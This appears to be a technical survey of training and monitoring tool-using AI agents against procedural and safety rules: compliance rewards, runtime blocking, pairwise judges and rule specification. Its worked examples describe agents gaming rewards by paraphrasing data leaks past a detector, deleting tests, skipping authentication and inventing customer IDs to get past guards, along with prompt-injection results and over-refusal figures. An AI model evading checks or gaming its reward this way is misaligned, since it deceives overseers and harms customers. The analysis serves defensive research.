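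Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, seek a lower bound on the probability that every turn of a conversation stays safe, whatever an attacker does within set limits. If each turn is at least 95% likely to stay safe from any safe point in the conversation, multiplying these probabilities gives a bound of about 60% over ten turns. A stronger assumption, that each turn is at least 98% likely to stay safe and preserve most of the remaining safety margin, raises the bound to about 82%. But the formal guarantee covers only attackers who make small character-level edits to known messages, up to five characters in the main experiments, and not users who change what the messages mean.

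## How are tool-using agents trained to follow a procedure?

An agent that calls tools leaves a record of its actions. A program can check the record of each run against written rules, and the developer can use the result as a training reward. When a rule is hard to write down precisely, such as "never help a customer commit fraud", the developer can have a language model judge whole runs instead.

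### Scoring a run against written rules

AgentLTL, which Elkoussy and Perez introduced in July 2026, supplements the usual temporal operators with ready-made predicates for which tools the agent called, how often, with which arguments and in what order. A rule can also range over values in the record, for example to require the agent to process every number that a tool returned.

Rules about order depend on these predicates more than on the temporal operators. By the paper's definitions, a predicate such as "the agent called *search*" describes the whole record, not a single step. Elkoussy and Perez intend the formula G(search → F cite) to mean that a citation follows every search, but under these definitions it is also true if the agent cited a source first and searched afterwards. To express the order, a rule needs a predicate that compares the positions of the two calls.

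For their benchmark, Elkoussy and Perez wrote 12 kinds of task with loops, branches and lists. The tools do simple arithmetic and have names like "tool_a", so an agent cannot rely on general knowledge and must follow the written procedure. For each task, a program carries out the procedure correctly and uses this reference run to generate constraints in six layers. The last column of the table gives equivalents for the refund agent.

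| Layer | Weight of each constraint | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of branch | 2 | Refund a faulty item and don't offer an exchange |
| Arguments taken from the request | 1.5 | Look up the order number the customer gave |
| Order of the whole sequence | 4 | Authenticate, read, refund, log |
| Order of particular pairs | 3 | Make the first refund before the first log entry |
| Number of calls | 3 | Make exactly two refunds |
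| Exact arguments, including computed values | 1 | Refund the price shown in the order |

The compliance score is

C = 1 − (total weight of broken constraints) / (total weight of all constraints).

In one task, the agent gets a list of numbers, sends the even ones to one tool and the odd ones to another, and adds up the results. The constraints for this task have a total weight of 46.5. An agent that breaks only the constraint on the whole sequence scores 1 − 4/46.5, or about 0.91. The constraints on exact arguments have a low weight because one early arithmetic mistake can make every later argument wrong.

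These constraints are stricter than the shop's rules, which allow many different sessions. The constraints fix the order and number of calls, so only the reference run's sequence of tools can earn a perfect score.

### Training on the score

The training reward combines three terms:

R = 0.5C + 0.25A + 0.25D.

A is 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format and 0 otherwise. D measures how closely the agent's calls match the reference run. It equals e^(−d), where d adds 0.5 for each call with wrong arguments and 1 for each wrong, missing or extra call. Suppose the reference run calls tool X and then tool Y. If the agent calls X with a wrong argument, makes an unnecessary call to Z and then calls Y correctly, d is 1.5 and D is about 0.22. This partial credit reduces the problem of rare rewards.

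Elkoussy and Perez trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 300 short tasks, with 16 attempts at each. They used GRPO, the group-comparison method from the previous section. The table compares the model before and after training.

| Test | Compliance | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Training patterns with new numbers (83 tasks) | 0.564 → 0.850 | 4.8% → 67.5% |
| Training patterns, some with extra calls (100 tasks) | 0.619 → 0.769 | 12.0% → 46.0% |
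| Two patterns left out of training (39 tasks) | 0.628 → 0.803 | 7.7% → 46.2% |
| Training patterns with new tool names (39 tasks) | 0.647 → 0.772 | 23.1% → 61.5% |
| Full benchmark (360 tasks) | 0.562 → 0.775 | 13.4% → 57.2% |

The full benchmark is harder than the training set, with reference runs of up to 50 calls. The untrained model averaged 50.5 calls per task, often cycling through the tools without making progress, and training cut the average to 9.1. Correct answers also rose from 13.3% to 46.7% on a graph-search task whose structure and tools were absent from training, so the model had learned more than particular sequences of tool names.

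Training did not improve performance on some patterns. The trained model solved none of the benchmark tasks that combine nested loops with branching. On a simpler nested-loop pattern in the training set, correct answers fell from six out of seven before training to one afterwards. Elkoussy and Perez attribute the untrained model's success to very short runs that happened to satisfy permissive rules. That could explain a high compliance score, but not how the model got the right answers.

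The results also don't show how much the rules contributed. Half of the reward came from the answer and the match with the reference run, and Elkoussy and Perez report no training run without the compliance score. They trained only one model.

### Why a weighted score is not a hard limit

If the shop trains its refund agent with this reward and gives the authentication rule a weight of 2 out of 46.5, breaking the rule lowers compliance by 2/46.5, or 0.043. Compliance counts for half of the reward, so this directly lowers the reward by about 0.02. Giving a correct answer instead of a wrong one in the right format adds 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225, more than ten times as much. Leaving aside the match with the reference run, skipping the login increases the expected reward if it raises the chance of a correct answer by about ten percentage points.

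Training discourages violations because, if two attempts are otherwise equal, the one that obeys the rule scores higher. But a higher score on other goals can make up for breaking the rule.

The shop could raise this rule's weight. If the other constraints have a total weight of 44.5, the rule would need a weight of about 410 for every run that obeys it to outscore every run that breaks it. It would then make up 90% of the compliance score, so mistakes in the rest of the procedure would barely lower it, and the shop could not give a second rule the same protection.

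Another option is to give no reward to a run that breaks the rule. *StateAlign* (Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2026) does this for a simple procedure, getting the necessary information before acting. During training, a run ends with zero reward if the agent attempts the main call too early. The paper's tests of Qwen3-8B show why agents need such training. When a required value was missing, the model identified the gap in 95% of its responses but asked the user for the value in only 65%. In one case, it decided to ask for a phone number and then called the tool with an invented one.

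If every attempt fails, however, they all get zero and the learner can't compare them. Lu and colleagues therefore add a signal for individual tokens. They pair each situation with a similar one that calls for a different action, such as one where the customer has already given the order number. A frozen copy of the original model calculates how likely each token would be in each situation, given a description of the right next steps. Training encourages tokens that are more likely in the actual situation and discourages those that are more likely in the other. It can thus encourage a useful sentence, such as "I need to ask for the order number", and discourage a harmful one in the same run, such as "the customer has probably given it already".

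Training Qwen3-8B with outcome rewards alone raised its accuracy on a benchmark of multi-turn tool use from 45.5% to 53.0%, and adding the token signal raised it to 55.2%. In another test, where no tool was available, the original model still invented a tool call in 59.8% of cases, compared with 62.2% for the model trained on outcomes alone and 56.1% for the model trained with both. Withholding the reward sets a stricter target during training, but it doesn't stop the trained agent from acting too early.

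### Blocking with the same rules

Elkoussy and Perez also used their constraints to intervene during runs, without changing the models' weights. A program checked each proposed call against the rules that it could already decide. They compared three settings:

- **No intervention.** The program only scored the finished run.
- **Warning.** The program blocked a forbidden call and explained why, but let it through if the agent immediately repeated it unchanged.
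- **Termination.** The program blocked forbidden calls and ended the run after repeated violations of the same constraint.

The table shows results for seven models, with 360 runs per model in each setting. The figures are for no intervention, warning and termination, in that order.

| Model | Compliance | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 / 0.717 / 0.623 | 32.5 / 30.0 / 27.5 |
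| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 / 0.961 / 0.877 | 50.8 / 91.1 / 50.0 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 / 0.829 / 0.799 | 43.3 / 40.3 / 41.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 / 0.867 / 0.530 | 55.6 / 78.6 / 32.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 / 0.896 / 0.937 | 98.9 / 84.2 / 91.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 / 0.823 / 0.739 | 94.4 / 71.1 / 64.4 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 / 0.891 / 0.724 | 82.8 / 76.7 / 59.7 |

Warnings raised compliance for five of the seven models. They lowered accuracy for five, although Elkoussy and Perez write that warnings helped most models on accuracy too. Average accuracy rose by two percentage points only because Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved so much. Termination lowered accuracy for every model, by 13 points on average, and lowered compliance for three. An agent that the program stops halfway can't recover from its mistake or make the remaining calls.

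The models repeated a forbidden call unchanged in only about 2% of cases, although repeating it would have overridden the block.

Enforcing a strict order can reduce accuracy. Without intervention, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 94% of tasks correctly but passed only 15% of the checks on the whole sequence. Warnings raised that pass rate to 66%, while correct answers fell to 71%. The loss might be acceptable if the order protects someone, as authentication does. It is harder to justify when an agent adds up a list, because the total is the same in any order. In its main tests, Agent-C's blocking increased the share of tasks completed within the rules, but those rules came from written customer-service policies, which leave the agent more freedom than a strict order does.

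These experiments can't settle whether blocking or training works better, because the trained model was much smaller than the seven in the blocking trial.

### When a program and a judge disagree

Written rules can also cover the content of an answer. In a separate test, Elkoussy and Perez asked three models where particular functions and classes were defined in 16 software projects. Their rule required every file, function or other identifier in the answer to appear in material the agent had read during the run. A program checked this, and a language model judged whether the record supported every claim in the answer.

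The program passed 20.9% of the answers and the judge passed 6.4%. They agreed on 77.6% of answers, but two checks with those pass rates would agree on about 75% by chance. One weakness of the written rule is that it passes "I don't know", because that answer names no file or function. If a developer used this rule alone as a reward, an agent could earn the full reward by always giving that answer.

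### Comparing whole runs

MOSAIC, a system by Agarwal and colleagues, relies on a judge for its safety signal. At each turn, the agent goes through a loop:

1. It plans the next step.
2. It can write a safety check, which considers possible harm, changes to permissions, irreversible effects and suspicious tool outputs.
3. It calls a tool, refuses or gives a final answer.

A refusal is a tool call that ends the run and records a reason. The agent decides when to write a check, and training can change how often it writes one.

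For each training task, the agent makes four attempts. GPT-4o compares each pair and picks the better attempt or declares a tie. An attempt earns 1 point for each win and 0.5 for each tie, so its safety reward is between 0 and 3. The full reward also includes up to 2 points for correct formatting and a penalty for turns longer than 400 tokens.

Suppose someone asks the refund agent to send them every customer's address for a fraud. The four attempts might earn these rewards:

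| Attempt | Wins and ties | Safety reward |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses at once | two wins, one tie | 2.5 |
| Refuses at once, in different words | two wins, one tie | 2.5 |
| Exports the addresses, then refuses to send them | one win | 1 |
| Exports and sends the addresses | none | 0 |

The final replies in the first three runs could be almost identical, but the third run has already created a file of private data that someone else might find. A judge that can only label each run "appropriate" or "inappropriate" would have to group this late refusal with either the immediate refusals or the completed fraud. Pairwise comparison can rank it between them, which rewards the agent for stopping earlier.

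The comparisons set no minimum standard. The rewards for four attempts always add up to 6, so even if all four send the addresses, the least harmful attempt can earn the highest reward and become more likely.

The judge can also be inconsistent. In an example from Agarwal and colleagues, a user asks for a summary of research on sound therapy. The judge preferred an attempt that read a research file to a refusal, and preferred the refusal to an answer from memory. Yet it called the attempt that read the file and the answer from memory a tie. The refusal earned 2 points and the answer from memory only 1, despite instructions to the judge that agents should not refuse harmless tasks. In one training run, the judge also chose the attempt shown first about 60% of the time. Randomising the order keeps this bias from favouring any attempt on average, but the bias still adds noise.

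### Safer or more willing?

Agarwal and colleagues trained three open models and tested them on benchmarks not used in training. "Planted instructions" are commands from an attacker in the user's message or a tool's output. The harm score is the average harm done across harmful tasks, and the other figures are fractions of tasks.

| Measure | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
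| Harm score | 0.18 → 0.09 | 0.09 → 0.08 | 0.06 → 0.09 |
| Harmful tasks refused | 0.74 → 0.87 | 0.86 → 0.89 | 0.94 → 0.88 |
| Harmless tasks refused | 0.13 → 0.15 | 0.13 → 0.23 | 0.43 → 0.19 |
| Planted instructions followed, user's message | 0.55 → 0.42 | 0.46 → 0.29 | 0.19 → 0.28 |
| Planted instructions followed, tool output | 0.40 → 0.33 | 0.46 → 0.43 | 0.28 → 0.39 |
| Harmless tasks completed | 0.90 → 0.84 | 0.44 → 0.85 | 0.78 → 0.91 |

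Qwen2.5-7B became safer on every safety measure but completed slightly fewer tasks. Phi-4 became more useful but less safe on every measure. The judge was instructed to favour helpfulness in unclear cases, so Phi-4, which initially refused 43% of harmless tasks, could increase its reward by refusing less. Agarwal and colleagues present these changes as correcting each model's main weakness, though a company that had chosen Phi-4 for its caution would lose some of that caution.

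Another version of Qwen2.5-7B, trained with a judge that scored each run separately, had a harm score of 0.14, compared with 0.09 for the pairwise version. It followed 51% of planted instructions in the user's message, compared with 42%. These results favour pairwise comparison, but the alternative judge could only answer "appropriate" or "inappropriate". A score with more levels might also have distinguished early from late refusals.

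The evidence for the explicit safety check is mixed. Qwen2.5-7B refused 87% of harmful tasks with the check and only 59% without it. But without the check, the model also followed fewer instructions planted in tool outputs (24%, compared with 33%), which contradicts the statement in the paper's text that removing the check made such attacks more successful. After training, Qwen3-4B-Thinking wrote a check on only 0.1% of turns, so the check can't explain most of its improvement.

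### Training on repaired failures

A judge that compares attempts can only choose among runs the agent has already produced. In May 2026, Yin and colleagues introduced FATE, which asks the agent to correct its failures and then trains it on the best corrections:

1. The agent attempts a set of tasks, and automatic checks identify the failures.
2. The same model receives the task, the failed run and feedback from the checks, and proposes eight corrected runs.
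3. Where the environment allows it, a program carries out each correction from the original starting point. It scores security, task completion, avoidance of needless refusals and valid use of tools.
4. The program discards corrections that fall below a minimum on any of the last three scores. It also discards any correction if another is at least as good on all four scores and better on one.
5. The model first learns to imitate the best remaining corrections, then practises producing new ones with reinforcement learning.

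Suppose an order record contains a planted instruction to email the customer list to an outside address, and the refund agent obeys it. A correction in which the agent refuses to help the customer would be secure but fail the minimum score for task completion. In a useful correction, the agent ignores the planted instruction and still issues the refund. But security has no minimum score, so if none of the eight corrections is secure, an insecure one can become a training example.

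During training, the model sees the failed run and the feedback, but a deployed agent sees only the task. The training therefore helps only if what the model learns from correcting mistakes carries over to its first attempts.

Yin and colleagues found that after two rounds, Qwen3-8B followed planted instructions in 54.0% of new tasks, down from 81.2%, and completed 39.2% of tasks under attack, up from 13.2%. It complied with 12.5% of harmful requests, down from 71.9%. Four models from other families improved by similar amounts.

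The trained model still followed more than half of the planted instructions. With a filter on its tools, the untrained model followed them at almost the same rate, 55.2%, but completed only 31.2% of tasks. The 33.5% reduction in attacks reported in the paper's summary is relative to the untrained model, although the summary says it is relative to strong baselines.

Checking the corrections with a second round of scoring reduced how often the model followed planted instructions. Without that round, it followed 62.1% of them. A version that optimised only security during reinforcement learning followed 55.2%, close to the full method's rate, but completed only 28.6% of tasks under attack.

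### Updating the guidance as well as the model

The methods so far change either the model or the program around it. *SafeEvolve* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, September 2026) updates both the model and the written guidance it receives. The guidance is a safety prompt and a collection of short instructions, called skills, from which the system retrieves a few for each task. One skill is an instruction to treat outside text as evidence and not as authority. The skills are not formal rules, and nothing forces the agent to follow them.

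After a batch of runs, another model proposes a change to one part of the guidance. The system tests the old and new versions on the same tasks and keeps the change only if the average reward rises enough and neither safety nor usefulness gets worse. The agent then trains with the guidance in its prompt, first on successful runs and then with reinforcement learning.

For Qwen3.5-4B, the score for carrying out harmful requests fell from 56.5 to 12.3 out of 100, and the score on harmless versions of the tasks fell from 83.1 to 71.3. Most of the safety gain did not require training the model, since the original weights with the improved skills had a harmful score of 16.8 and a harmless score of 77.5. Reinforcement learning without the guidance raised the harmful score to 63.8 and halved the number of ordinary tool tasks the agent completed.

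Training contributed more for the older Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The harmful score was about 15 with or without training, but training raised the harmless score from 50.5 to 63.4 and the refusal rate for harmful requests from 23% to 72%.

The absolute rate at which agents follow planted instructions depends heavily on the test set-up. Mao and colleagues and Yin and colleagues both measured it on the benchmark AgentDojo, but an untrained Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters followed 13% of the instructions in one study and 84% in the other. The two teams may have used different versions of the model and different attacks, so a shop would have to measure the rate for its own agent and tools.

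## Where do the rules come from, and how do they go wrong?

The methods described so far start with a given rule. Developers can write it themselves, have a language model translate it from a written policy, or have an algorithm infer it from examples of good and bad behaviour. In each case, an agent can obey the rule perfectly and still do what the shop wanted to prevent.

### Rules that people write

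AgentSpec, one of the guards compared with Agent-C earlier, comes from *Customizable Runtime Enforcement for Safe and Reliable LLM Agents* (2025). A rule in its language has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when the agent is about to make a payment (trigger) and the amount is above a set limit (condition), it must first ask the user to confirm (response).

Temporal formulas are easy to get wrong, even for specialists. *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Safety Properties from Examples in Relational Domains* (Rens, Yang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example that lithium and water-based substances must be in different trucks within 20 steps, with 80% certainty. The formula uses G≤20, which means "at every step for 20 steps", instead of F≤20, which means "at some step within 20 steps". Under the paper's logic, the formula also requires only that some lithium container and some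 water-based one be in different trucks, so one separated pair satisfies it even if another pair shares a truck. The formula is only an illustration, but a guard built on it would enforce the wrong rule.

### Rules that models translate

*NeuroSTAR* (2026) describes three generations of translators. The first matched sentences to a fixed library of patterns, the second used small translation models fine-tuned on pairs of sentences and formulas, and the third uses large language models.

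*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, calls specification the bottleneck for safe agents. Its best-known figure is that only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations have the right meaning. That range comes from a single benchmark of planning problem descriptions, not temporal rules, and the review gives the evidence its lowest certainty rating.

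Two other studies measured temporal logic directly. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) combines a neural translator with grammar checks and repairs. *LTLGuard* (2026) restricts a small model to valid grammar and shows it similar worked examples.

| Translator | Target | Valid syntax | Correct meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Planning problems | 96.1% | 24.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with five examples | LTL, *NeuroNL2LTL* test | 79.8% | 15.4% |
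| *NeuroNL2LTL* | LTL, same test | 93.7% | 27.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B alone | LTL, *LTLGuard* test | close to 100% | 68.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B with *LTLGuard* | LTL, same test | close to 100% | 78.6% |

The results depend heavily on the test, and the general-purpose models in the table date from 2024, so current models probably do better. Still, the gap between syntax and meaning appears in every row, and simple automatic checks don't close it. In the *NeuroNL2LTL* test, 86.2% of the outputs were valid, satisfiable and non-trivial, but at most about a third of the formulas that passed these checks were correct. Even at 78.6% accuracy per rule, a policy with ten rules would be entirely correct only 9% of the time if the errors were independent.

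*RESTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shows typical errors that a fine-tuned Llama 3 model makes when writing signal temporal logic. The first two formulas below leave out an outer "always".

| Requirement | Model's formula | Correct formula |
|---|---|---|
| If z₁ is below 0.2, z₂ stays below 0.3 from 1 to 3 time units later | z₁ < 0.2 → F_[1,3] z₂ < 0.3 | z₁ < 0.2 → G_[1,3] z₂ < 0.3 |
| If the radar detects an obstacle behind a reversing car, brake within 2 seconds | obstacle → F_[0,2] brake | obstacle ∧ reverse → F_[0,2] brake |
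| The temperature stays above 22 °C for two hours, then exceeds 30 °C at some time in the next two | G_[0,120] T > 22 ∧ F_[0,240] T > 30 ∧ G_[120,240] T > 30 | G_[0,2] T > 22 ∧ F_[2,4] T > 30 |

The first formula accepts a signal that briefly dips below 0.3. The second makes a car that is driving forwards brake for an obstacle behind it. Fang and colleagues classify the third error as redundancy, but it also changes the meaning. If the model's numbers are in minutes, its formula requires the temperature to stay above 30 °C throughout the last two hours.

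RESTL reduces such errors with reinforcement learning. Four reward models score each formula on whether it uses the right atomic propositions, whether its meaning in plain language resembles the original sentence, whether its length is close to that of a reference formula, and how much text it shares with the reference. Fang and colleagues report that this beats earlier methods in automatic and human evaluations. However, none of the scores tests whether the formula is logically equivalent to the reference. Writing F instead of G leaves the propositions and the length unchanged, so only the scores for meaning and shared text can detect that error.

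A better translator also can't supply details the policy leaves out. If the policy says "log refunds promptly", someone has to decide how many steps "promptly" allows. Dantas and colleagues describe one tool, NL2Spec, that asks the user when a requirement is ambiguous.

### Rules that algorithms infer

An algorithm can also search for a rule that accepts the good examples and rejects the bad ones. In Rens and colleagues' method, an expert marks a state as unsafe if she thinks the probability of a dangerous situation within k steps is at least a given threshold. The algorithm generates candidate formulas and uses a model of the environment to find one that holds in every safe state and no unsafe state.

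*Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning* (Yifru and Baheri, 2024) starts from a template, such as "always stay more than c metres away", and learns only the number c. The method alternates between fitting c to labelled trajectories and training a policy under the resulting limit. An expert then labels the new policy's trajectories for the next round. In the paper's tests, the policies performed about as well as policies trained with the true limits. But the template has to be right, because no value of c in a distance rule will capture a danger that comes from speed.

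The main difficulty is that many rules fit the same examples. Suppose the refund shop has two good sessions, (*auth*, *read*, *refund*) and (*auth*, *read*), and one bad session, (*read*, *refund*). All four rules below accept both good sessions and reject the bad one, but they disagree about new sessions.

| Candidate rule | Customer only asks about opening hours | *read*, *auth*, *refund* |
|---|---|---|
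| Authenticate before reading: ¬read W auth | accepts | rejects |
| Authenticate before refunding: ¬refund W auth | accepts | accepts |
| Authenticate at some point: F auth | rejects | accepts |
| Authenticate at the first step: auth | rejects | rejects |

Learners often break such ties by choosing the shortest rule, which here is the last one. It would force customers to log in before asking about opening hours. Labelling the two new sessions would be enough to identify the correct rule among these four. A developer therefore learns more from sessions that the candidate rules classify differently than from more sessions like the first three.

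Parac and Nodari also balance fit against length when they learn reward machines from noisy labels. Their program minimises the length of the description plus a penalty for each trace it fails to explain, with smaller penalties for traces whose labels are uncertain. Suppose a description of length 12 explains every trace, and one of length 7 misses only a trace with an uncertain label, for a penalty of 4. The program chooses the shorter description because its total is 11 rather than 12. It learns a new machine whenever the agent produces a trace that the current machine probably wouldn't accept.

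Examples in natural language are just as ambiguous. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) proposes learning constraints from good and bad conversations, and tests the idea in a small text-based navigation game. In one of the paper's bad examples, a model names Berlin as the capital of France and then insults the user. That example alone can't show whether the constraint forbids errors, insults or both.

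### Satisfied because nothing happened

Suppose the shop requires every accepted request to get a reply, G(accepted → F reply), and the agent produces this trace:

1. A customer asks for a refund, and the agent does not accept the request.
2. The customer asks again, and the agent again does not accept it.
3. The session ends.

The rule holds because *accepted* is never true. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. According to *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010), the first formal definition, from 1994, covered this case, an implication whose condition never occurs. Under the general definition given in *LASA* (2025), a system satisfies a formula vacuously if part of the formula has no effect on the result. Refusals satisfied AgentLTL's grounding rule for a similar reason. This matters more in reinforcement learning than in ordinary software because the learner may find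 that avoiding requests is the easiest way to earn the reward.

*Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) describes a test for a single trace. The test rewrites the rule without the arrow, as G(¬accepted ∨ F reply), then replaces one atomic proposition, together with any "not" in front of it, with "false". If the trace still satisfies the rule, the replaced part was not needed to satisfy it. Here, replacing *reply* leaves G ¬accepted, which is true on the trace, so the test flags it.

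A flag does not always indicate a problem. In a normal session that ends with a reply, replacing ¬accepted leaves G F reply, which is also true, so the test flags that session too. A rule whose condition never occurs in thousands of sessions is a more useful sign of a problem.

Some formulas contain a part that is redundant whatever the system does. The 2016 paper's example requires a car to exceed 100 within 10 seconds, or to reach a moment from which it exceeds 80 within another 10 seconds. The first option is redundant because any car above 100 is also above 80.

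Commercial tools for checking hardware and software designs routinely test for vacuity, but *Bounded Loops* (2026) points out that nothing equivalent exists for the hand-written checks in most agent software. For example, a script might let a coding agent finish once no test fails, even if the agent has deleted the tests and there are none left to fail.

### Missing rules

This session satisfies all three of the shop's original rules:

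1. The agent authenticates Mr Khan.
2. It reads his order.
3. It refunds the order to a bank account that someone typed into the chat.
4. It logs the refund.

The rules cover order, number and logging, but not where the money goes. A monitor can't report this omission because it checks only the rules it is given.

Agents can find such gaps by themselves. Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which a guard blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions in simulated customer service. In most settings, however, the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, mainly because they invented customer identifiers to get past the authentication checks. None of the seven guards the review compares fully checks whether an identifier is genuine. The study used two open-weight models, and nobody has replicated it. Agent-C's blocking, described earlier, increased the number of tasks completed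 within the rules. The missing rule is simple to state, since a program can compare each identifier with the shop's records.

### Wrong labels

A correct formula gives wrong verdicts if the labelling function is wrong. Suppose the agent requests a login, the tool replies that it has sent the customer a code, and the labelling function records this as *auth*. The agent then reads the order. The recorded trace is (*auth*, *read*), which satisfies the authentication rule, although nobody has entered the code.

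Small error rates also add up over a session. Suppose a detector looks for leaks of personal data. It catches 90% of leaks and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless steps. Sessions have 50 steps, and one session in a hundred contains a single leak. If the errors are independent, then:

- a clean session triggers at least one alarm with probability 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39.5%;
- a session with a leak triggers at least one with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.99⁴⁹, or about 93.9%;
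- the share of flagged sessions that really contain a leak is 0.01 × 0.939 / (0.01 × 0.939 + 0.99 × 0.395), or about 2.3%.

This happens because the automaton for the rule G ¬leak never leaves the "violated" state once it enters it, so one false alarm marks the whole session as a violation. To flag fewer than 1% of clean sessions, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 5,000 steps.

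Using the detector's labels as a reward makes things worse. Suppose an agent gains 1 point whenever it reveals another customer's data, because the answer seems more helpful, and loses 5 points if the detector notices. The detector catches 90% of leaks in plain wording but only 10% of paraphrased ones. Ignoring false alarms, the average rewards are:

| Behaviour | With correct labels | With the detector's labels |
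|---|---|---|
| No leak | 0 | 0 |
| Plain leak | 1 − 5 = −4 | 1 − 0.9 × 5 = −3.5 |
| Paraphrased leak | 1 − 5 = −4 | 1 − 0.1 × 5 = +0.5 |

Training on the detector's labels therefore teaches the agent to paraphrase. Suppose the agent used to leak in 20% of sessions, always in plain wording, and the detector flagged leaks in 18%. If the agent now leaks a paraphrase in every session, the detector flags 10%, so the measured rate almost halves while the true rate rises fivefold. With a penalty above 10, the agent would lose points on average by leaking these paraphrases, but a wording that the detector catches only 1% of the time would need a penalty above 100. At that level, false alarms would deduct an average of 1 point for every harmless step.

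In Li and colleagues' experiments with noisy labels, the agents received correct rewards during training and faced uncertain labels only when choosing actions, so they could learn when not to rely on the labels. An agent whose reward comes from the detector does not get that correction.

### Conflicting rules

Suppose one manager requires the agent to log each refund at the next step, G(refund → X log), and another requires it to confirm each refund to the customer at the next step, G(refund → X confirm). The agent can take only one action per step. The trace (*auth*, *read*, *refund*, *log*, *confirm*) breaks the second rule, and swapping *log* and *confirm* breaks the first instead.

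A basic consistency test misses this conflict, because a solver that looks for any trace satisfying both rules will find one in which the agent never issues a refund. The conflict appears only if the developer also requires a refund in the trace by adding F refund. The same test is worth running for the condition of every rule.

Rules in plain language can conflict too. Constitutional AI, for example, trains models on a list of written principles. Dantas and colleagues point out that when two of these principles conflict, the text doesn't determine which should take priority, and nobody can prove that the model complies with either.

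### Comparing two readings of the same manual

Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MANTRA*, check rules by having a language model formalise the same text twice. From part of a manual and a list of tools, the model writes a task with a set of checks, such as "call this tool before that one". Separately, it writes a world model that states what must be true before each tool call and what changes afterwards. The solver Z3 then searches all traces of up to 16 calls for disagreements in two directions:

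- **Forward:** a trace passes every check but breaks a precondition in the world model. The checks may be too weak.
- **Backward:** the world model allows a trace that fails exactly one check. That check may be too strict.

Suppose a purchasing manual tells staff to look at the inventory before sending someone to fetch an item from the warehouse. The checks require the agent to send someone, but not to look at the inventory first. The solver finds a trace in which the agent sends someone without looking. A language model then decides which version is wrong and proposes a repair, and the solver searches again.

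This process and a final review by the researchers reduced 703 generated tasks in six domains to 285. Anand and colleagues found no case in which both versions contained the same invented rule. This is encouraging because GPT-5.4 wrote both versions and could have misread the manual the same way twice.

The method still misses disagreements that need more than 16 calls. The forward search, as published, also assumes that any tool the checks don't mention follows the world model. So if the checks should forbid a purchase order for an item in stock but never mention purchase orders, the search won't reveal the omission.

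### Auditing finished sessions

*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, a tool that uses a language model instead of a formal language to check whether an agent followed its instructions. The model extracts explicit rules from the instructions, with a separate call for each type of rule, and further calls judge whether a finished session followed them. The paper applies AgentPex to 424 customer-service sessions by three older models.

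Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke at least one procedure in 48 (83%) of the 58 sessions in which it got a perfect outcome score. Many of its 723 violations were minor, including 449 that consisted of writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. Skipping required authentication was a serious violation. Only o4-mini did this, and it did so seven times, although the three models had similar outcome scores.

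Sharma and colleagues compared AgentPex's scores with task outcomes, not with human judgements of whether each violation was real. In pairs of one failed and one successful session, the score for rules about the agent's messages is lower for the failed session 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. AgentPex can penalise an agent for breaking rules that nobody wrote. In one session it deducted points because the agent didn't look up two flight bookings again after cancelling them, a step that came from AgentPex's own predicted plan. It also penalises one mistake twice if it extracts the same rule under two headings.

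### A formula or a judge?

A program that evaluates a formula gives the same verdict on the same trace every time, and it counts correctly. Language models have been less reliable. MOSAIC's judge, as described earlier, sometimes contradicted itself. In Nguyen's *VerAct* experiments, having models verify their own actions reduced performance by 41%, mostly because they got the order of events wrong or made arithmetic errors. With a symbolic checker instead, agents broke no constraint in 28,080 episodes and succeeded in 80.1% of them. But if the formula is wrong, the program makes the same mistake every time. A judge that reads the original policy may avoid such a mistake, for example by not requiring a login for a question about opening hours.

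Some concepts can't be written as formulas. Suppose the shop forbids its agent to be manipulative. "This offer ends tonight" is useful information if it is true and undue pressure if it is false. A program can reject any deadline that isn't in the offer's record, but that check won't catch an agent that makes customers feel guilty for asking for a refund. A judge might recognise both kinds of manipulation. Neither a formula nor a judge can detect some harms by checking one session at a time. For example, no single session shows that a reply depends on another customer's secrets.

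Sharma and colleagues suggest matching each kind of rule to a suitable mechanism, with programs checking formats, order and counts, and judges assessing tone and meaning. The two can also work on the same rule. For example, a judge decides whether each message is manipulative, and an automaton ensures that the agent hands the conversation to a member of staff after the first manipulative one.

The judge's mistakes then become label errors. With the error rates from the leak example, about 40% of harmless fifty-step sessions would end in a handover. Waiting for a second alarm would reduce this to about 9%, but the agent would keep control in almost two-thirds of sessions that contain exactly one manipulative message.
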